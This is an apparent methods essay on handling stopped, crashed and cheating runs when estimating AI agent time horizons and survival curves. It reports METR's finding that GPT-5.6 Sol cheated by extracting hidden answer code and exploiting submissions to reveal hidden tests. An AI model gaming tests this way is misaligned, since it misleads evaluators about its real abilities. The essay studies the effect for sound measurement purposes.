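*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that horizons rose by 28–47% when the failed attempts were put back in. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by 14%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that lengthens all the tasks by the same factor also raises old and new models' horizons by the same factor. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers.

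METR handled the time limit differently for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, so eight hours is a cutoff, not a completion time. METR set each task's length at eight hours and avoided the censoring problem by redefining success for agents as reaching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that are at least eight hours long, only five have measured human times. These are probably the five RE-Bench tasks. If so, METR has not observed how long a person takes to complete any of its longest tasks, and the horizons of the strongest models depend mainly on estimates. For tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

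Errors of that size push the horizon up instead, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are more likely to be ones that METR overestimated, and agents that pass them get too much credit. METR simulated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% on average, though METR can't rule out a much smaller or larger effect. The reduction is similar in size to the increase that ErnestScribbler found from counting failed attempts, but the estimates come from separate analyses, so they may not cancel out.

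## Runs that stop for a reason linked to failure

Agents can stop for reasons connected with failure, as people do when they quit a task that looks too long. A model may cheat on a task it can't solve, or use up its budget repeating steps without making progress. The Kaplan–Meier and constant-hazard estimates can then be badly wrong.

### What the estimates assume about stopped runs

Let T be the time at which a run would fail, and C the time at which something else would stop it. The tester sees only whichever comes first. At each failure time, the Kaplan–Meier method divides the number of failures by the number of runs still under observation. This gives the right hazard only if

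P(fails at t | T ≥ t and C ≥ t) = P(fails at t | T ≥ t).

The runs still under observation at time t must have the same hazard as all the runs that would have lasted until t if nothing had stopped them. The constant-hazard estimate needs the same condition, because its factor for a run that stops at time c, exp(−λc), doesn't account for any link between the stop and how close the run might have been to failing.

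The condition holds if T and C are independent. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) states a version for agents. In that version, T is the step at which a run's outcome becomes settled, and T and C must be independent among runs of the same task. A step limit fixed in advance meets this condition, but a monitor that halts runs because they look likely to fail does not.

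The records can't show whether stopping times are independent of failure times, because nobody observes both for the same run. Suppose 50 of 100 runs stop on day 100, before any has failed, and 25 of the other 50 fail on day 200. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that last past day 200 is 50%. The records would be the same if all the stopped runs would have failed on day 101, making the true share 25%, or if they would all have lasted past day 200, making it 75%.

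Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved the general result for animals exposed to several possible causes of death. Whatever the data look like, some set of independent survival times would produce exactly the same data. Tsiatis points out that a good fit to a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the times are independent.

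His example has two causes of death with the joint survival function

P(T₁ > t₁ and T₂ > t₂) = exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ (delta) sets how strongly the two times depend on each other. For agents, we can read cause 1 as failure and cause 2 as some other stop. Without the other stop, the share surviving to time t would be exp(−0.1t), with a median of 6.9, whatever the value of δ. But the hazard of failure among runs still under observation is 0.1 + δt, so an analyst who assumes independence will calculate exp(−0.1t − δt²/2). The median is then 4.7 if δ is 0.02 and 2.9 if δ is 0.1 (own calculations). These estimates are too low because the stops tend to remove the runs that would have lasted longest. When stops remove the runs closest to failing, the estimate is too high.

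Information about each run, such as the task or the model, can help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds once such information is included. However, these conditions apply to two particular families of survival models, so the analyst has to assume one of those families instead.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

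In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

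The estimated 50% time horizon depends on what happens to those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the interval in the first row is 8 times the lower end (own calculations). Counting cheating as failure is right for measuring what the model completes within the rules. If an analyst instead wants to know how the model would have done without cheating, the results of the cheating runs are unknown, and discarding those runs is one way to handle that.

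Discarding a run isn't the same as censoring it at the moment of cheating. A discarded run contributes nothing to the estimate, while a censored run still contributes the honest work before that moment. Suppose an agent with a constant hazard attempts ten eight-hour tasks. It passes four honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on the other four, each time after doing work that would take a person four hours. If the analyst censors the four cheating runs, the likelihood is

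exp(−8λ)⁴ × exp(−4λ)⁴ × (1 − exp(−8λ))² = exp(−48λ) × (1 − exp(−8λ))².

This is largest when exp(8λ) = 4/3, which gives a half-life of 8 × ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 19.3 hours. The other treatments use only the share of runs that passed.

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Estimated half-life (hours) |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (4 of 10 pass) | 6.1 |
| Discard (4 of 6 pass) | 13.7 |
| Censor after four hours | 19.3 |
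| Count as successes (8 of 10 pass) | 24.9 |

(Own calculations.)

Censoring gives a longer half-life than discarding because it adds 16 hours of work without adding a failure. METR couldn't easily censor its own runs, since it scores each one only as a pass or a fail. Someone would have to judge how much of a person's work the agent had done before it cheated. Censoring also assumes that the cheating runs would otherwise have failed at the same rate as the rest. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, those runs would have been more likely to fail, and both the discarded and the censored estimates are too high.

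METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The two lower figures depend on how well it detects cheating, because both count a run that passes by undetected cheating as a success. METR also thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks most useful for locating the horizon, so the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

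### Crashes caused by a content filter

Software outside the agent can also end a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. In many runs of one system, Magentic-One, the orchestrator (the agent that directs the others) sent a request to review progress, and the model provider's content filter rejected it. These runs crashed, and the *harness* (the program that runs the agents) then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

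Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 failed runs in Who&When, a public collection, for this crash. They found it in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 runs of the other system. Because the collection contains only failed runs, 45% is a share of failures, not the chance that a run crashes. In 25 of the 26 runs, the harness supplied the answer. Who&When labels each failure with the agent responsible, and for 21 of those 25 runs the label is an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browses the web.

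How to classify the crash depends on the question. It is a failure for a customer who needs the whole system to deliver an answer, but a researcher studying the agents' own mistakes would call it a *competing event*, because it ends the run before such a mistake can cause a failure. The researcher could also treat the run as censored to estimate how long the agents would last without the filter. That assumes the crashed runs would have had the same risk of failing later as the others, which is doubtful because the filter reacts to the text of the request, and that text depends on the task and on what the agents have done so far.

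In some runs, an agent made a mistake before the crash. Across the annotated Who&When runs, the earliest mistake that led to the failure came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 8 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a harness fault as a second problem, independent of that mistake. If the failure event is the first mistake that leads to a wrong result, these runs failed before they crashed. The evidence for when mistakes happened is weaker than the evidence for how many runs crashed, because no human annotators checked the AI model's work.

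The error code alone doesn't show whether the model caused the error. The content filter returned an HTTP 400, a standard code for a rejected request. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of cases in which agents overran their budgets, describes a test in which none of the ten runs finished because of errors with the same code. The model sometimes wrote malformed tool calls, and the agent program ran out of retries before reaching its iteration limit. An analyst should count those runs as failures because the model's output ended them.

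Raghu and colleagues had a similar problem with WebShop, a simulated online store. In 192 of 500 runs, the harness couldn't read the model's output. Malformed output is probably a sign that the agent was struggling, so they didn't treat these runs as censored and left them out of the main analysis. But any success rate calculated from the remaining runs would omit 38% of the attempts, probably including many of the worst.

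### Budgets that run out sooner for struggling agents

Under a message cap like Vending-Bench's, a stuck agent may use more messages per simulated day and so reach the cap on an earlier day. A loop can cause this. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 possible endless loops. In one, a planner kept prompting the model for a plan until the reply had the right format, with no limit on attempts.

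To see how large the bias can be, suppose half of an agent's runs go well, use 10 messages a day and have a half-life of 1,000 days. The other half get stuck in loops, use 40 messages a day and have a half-life of 100 days. A cap of 2,000 messages stops the healthy runs on day 200 and the looping runs on day 50.

| | True value | Estimate under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Alive on day 50 | 84% | 84% (Kaplan–Meier) |
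| Alive on day 200 | 56% | 75% (Kaplan–Meier) |
| Median survival time | 260 days | 376 days (constant hazard) |

(Own calculations, for a very large number of runs.)

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is correct until day 50. After that, only healthy runs remain under observation, and the method applies their low hazard to the looping runs too.

#### Scoring the limit as a failure

Many tests count any run that hits a limit as a failure. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, tested whether agents learn from earlier tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. They list four common ways for a run to fail:

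- The agent submits a wrong answer.
- It reaches the task limit without submitting one.
- It breaks the required format.
- It overflows the model's context window.

This is reasonable for a success rate within a stated budget, but an estimate of survival time should treat the task limit and context overflow differently. A run that reaches the task limit is censored, because the tester chose that limit. A context overflow is a failure of that agent, because the context window belongs to the model, although a model with a larger window might have continued.

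Some of Zheng and colleagues' settings have no score because the computer ran out of memory when agents were given many examples of earlier successes. Reasoning models were prone to this because their outputs are long. With 64 examples, most of the models compared on database tasks have no score, so any ranking at that setting covers only the models whose runs fit in memory.

The limits can also differ between agents in the same test. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a run that times out or crashes scores zero, and the testers don't repeat it. The agent program Agent-Zero times out after 1,200 seconds, and the others time out after 300. A run that needs 600 seconds could therefore succeed with Agent-Zero but would score zero with any of the others.

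#### Testing what a larger budget would change

Testers can raise the limit to check whether the stopped runs would have failed anyway. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model hit the token limit in about 81% of the tasks it failed. A much larger token budget barely improved its success rate, so counting those runs as failures caused little error.

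Other tests show a larger effect. In *EpiBench* (2026), where agents carry out research tasks, raising the cap from 5 tool calls to 10 improved success across the models and sharply reduced the share of runs that hit the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 changed little. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents acting on 3D scenes, scored the same runs under limits from 10 to 150 steps. As the limit increased, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points and the ranking of the systems changed.

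Agents sometimes finish the job before they hit the limit. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their abilities into cheap programs. The token budget stopped 21 of 60 runs, but 13 of those had already delivered the required output.

The most direct check is to resume the stopped runs. Raghu and colleagues did this for HotpotQA, a question-answering test on which their 7-step cap had stopped 458 of 2,000 runs. They sampled 100 of these and continued each one up to ten times from where it had stopped. In the 87 with enough usable continuations, the agent succeeded 24% of the time on average, compared with 58% for runs that had finished within the cap. Success rates varied widely among the resumed runs, with 68% never succeeding and 23% succeeding more than half the time.

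Leaving out the stopped runs therefore gives a success rate of 58%, and counting them as failures gives 45%. Using the results of their continuations gives about 50% (own calculations, excluding 13 runs with unreadable output). The cap biases a success rate based only on finished runs, but it wouldn't bias a Kaplan–Meier estimate up to step 7, because it came at the same step in every run.

### Remedies, and which work with five runs

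This example of the remedies uses five invented runs, each limited to 300 simulated days. Two runs failed, on days 60 and 220. A provider error stopped a third on day 100, and a token limit stopped a fourth on day 150 while the agent was looping. The fifth reached day 300. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of surviving to day 300 is 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.40, which is valid only if the two stopped runs would have fared like the runs that continued.

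#### Worst-case and best-case bounds

If both stopped runs would have failed by day 300, one of the five survives. If both would have lasted, three do. The true share for these five runs is therefore between 0.20 and 0.60. In general,

share still running at t ≤ S(t) ≤ 1 − share that has failed by t.

Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit bounds of this kind to Peterson and call them sharp at each point in time, meaning that no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true value without further assumptions.

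Bounds are usable with five runs, but they account only for uncertainty from missing outcomes. Including sampling error, by taking the lower exact binomial limit for one survivor and the upper limit for three, widens the range to 0.005–0.95 (own calculation).

The bounds on the HotpotQA success rate are 45% and 68% (own calculation). METR's 11.3 and 270 hours are rough bounds on the horizon GPT-5.6 Sol would have had without the cheating METR detected. They are rough because extra passes on short tasks can lower METR's fitted horizon, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6.

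If the tester has saved the state of a stopped run, they can resume the run and replace the bounds with a real result. This is often the best option with five runs, because there are only one or two to resume.

#### Competing-risk curves

*Estimation of cumulative incidence functions in competing risks studies* (2002) defines the *cumulative incidence function* for a cause j as the probability that a case has ended by time t and that j was the cause. To estimate it, the analyst adds up one term for each time at which runs ended for that reason:

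Fⱼ(t) = Σ G(tᵢ) × dᵢⱼ/nᵢ.

Here G(tᵢ) is the estimated share of runs that have not stopped for any reason just before tᵢ, and dᵢⱼ is the number of the nᵢ runs at risk that end at tᵢ for reason j. In the five-run example, the formula gives 0.40 for agent failure by day 300, 0.20 for provider errors and 0.20 for the token limit. The remaining 0.20 is the run that was still going.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate implies that 0.60 of runs would fail by day 300 if there were no provider errors or token limits. The cumulative incidence of 0.40 describes what happened with those errors and limits in place, so it needs no assumption about what the stopped runs would have done later. It describes these five runs, but with so few runs its 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.85 (own calculation). Analysts should plot all the causes together, because an agent whose runs often crash has fewer chances to fail and can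 look reliable on the failure curve alone.

#### Weighting by the chance of being censored

If the tester knows how likely each run was to continue, the runs that did continue can stand in for similar ones that stopped. Suppose 100 runs reach a message limit, 40 of them looping, and the tester can afford to continue only 40. A random draw selects 10 of the looping runs and 30 of the other 60. By day 300, 8 of the 10 and 3 of the 30 have failed. Each looping run represents four runs and each of the others represents two, so the estimate is

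8 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 38 failures per 100 runs.

Without weights it would be 11 out of 40, or 28%.

In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) use this method to predict how many interactions an agent needs to complete a task. They choose at random, with known probabilities, which runs to continue, so the censoring is independent by design. The method also requires every run to have some chance of continuing. A message cap that stops all the looping runs violates this requirement, because no looping runs remain to be given extra weight.

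Without random selection, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the records, which takes many runs and assumes that the records contain whatever made a stop more likely. Weighting isn't practical with five runs, because one run with a large weight could determine the result. Maor Lotan and colleagues found that weighting alone gave overly cautious predictions even over long series of tasks, so they added a correction.

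#### Logging the reason for every stop

None of these methods works if the tester doesn't know why a run ended. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests agents on electrical power grids, gives every run one of five labels: success, budget exhausted, timeout, model failure or tool failure. An agent test could add labels for cheating and provider errors, and record whether the agent was looping and what it had already delivered. Recording this takes almost no effort and is just as useful when there are few runs.

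Good records can also show that a limit matters little. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests robot agents, only 8.6% of the failed runs with a recorded ending had used up their budget, and for three of the agents none had. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) checked whether turn limits explained why some agents did worse on hard programming tasks. In a small trial, all four patches failed, and the runs with a higher limit finished without using the extra budget. But the records of how runs had ended were incomplete, which restricted what this check could establish.
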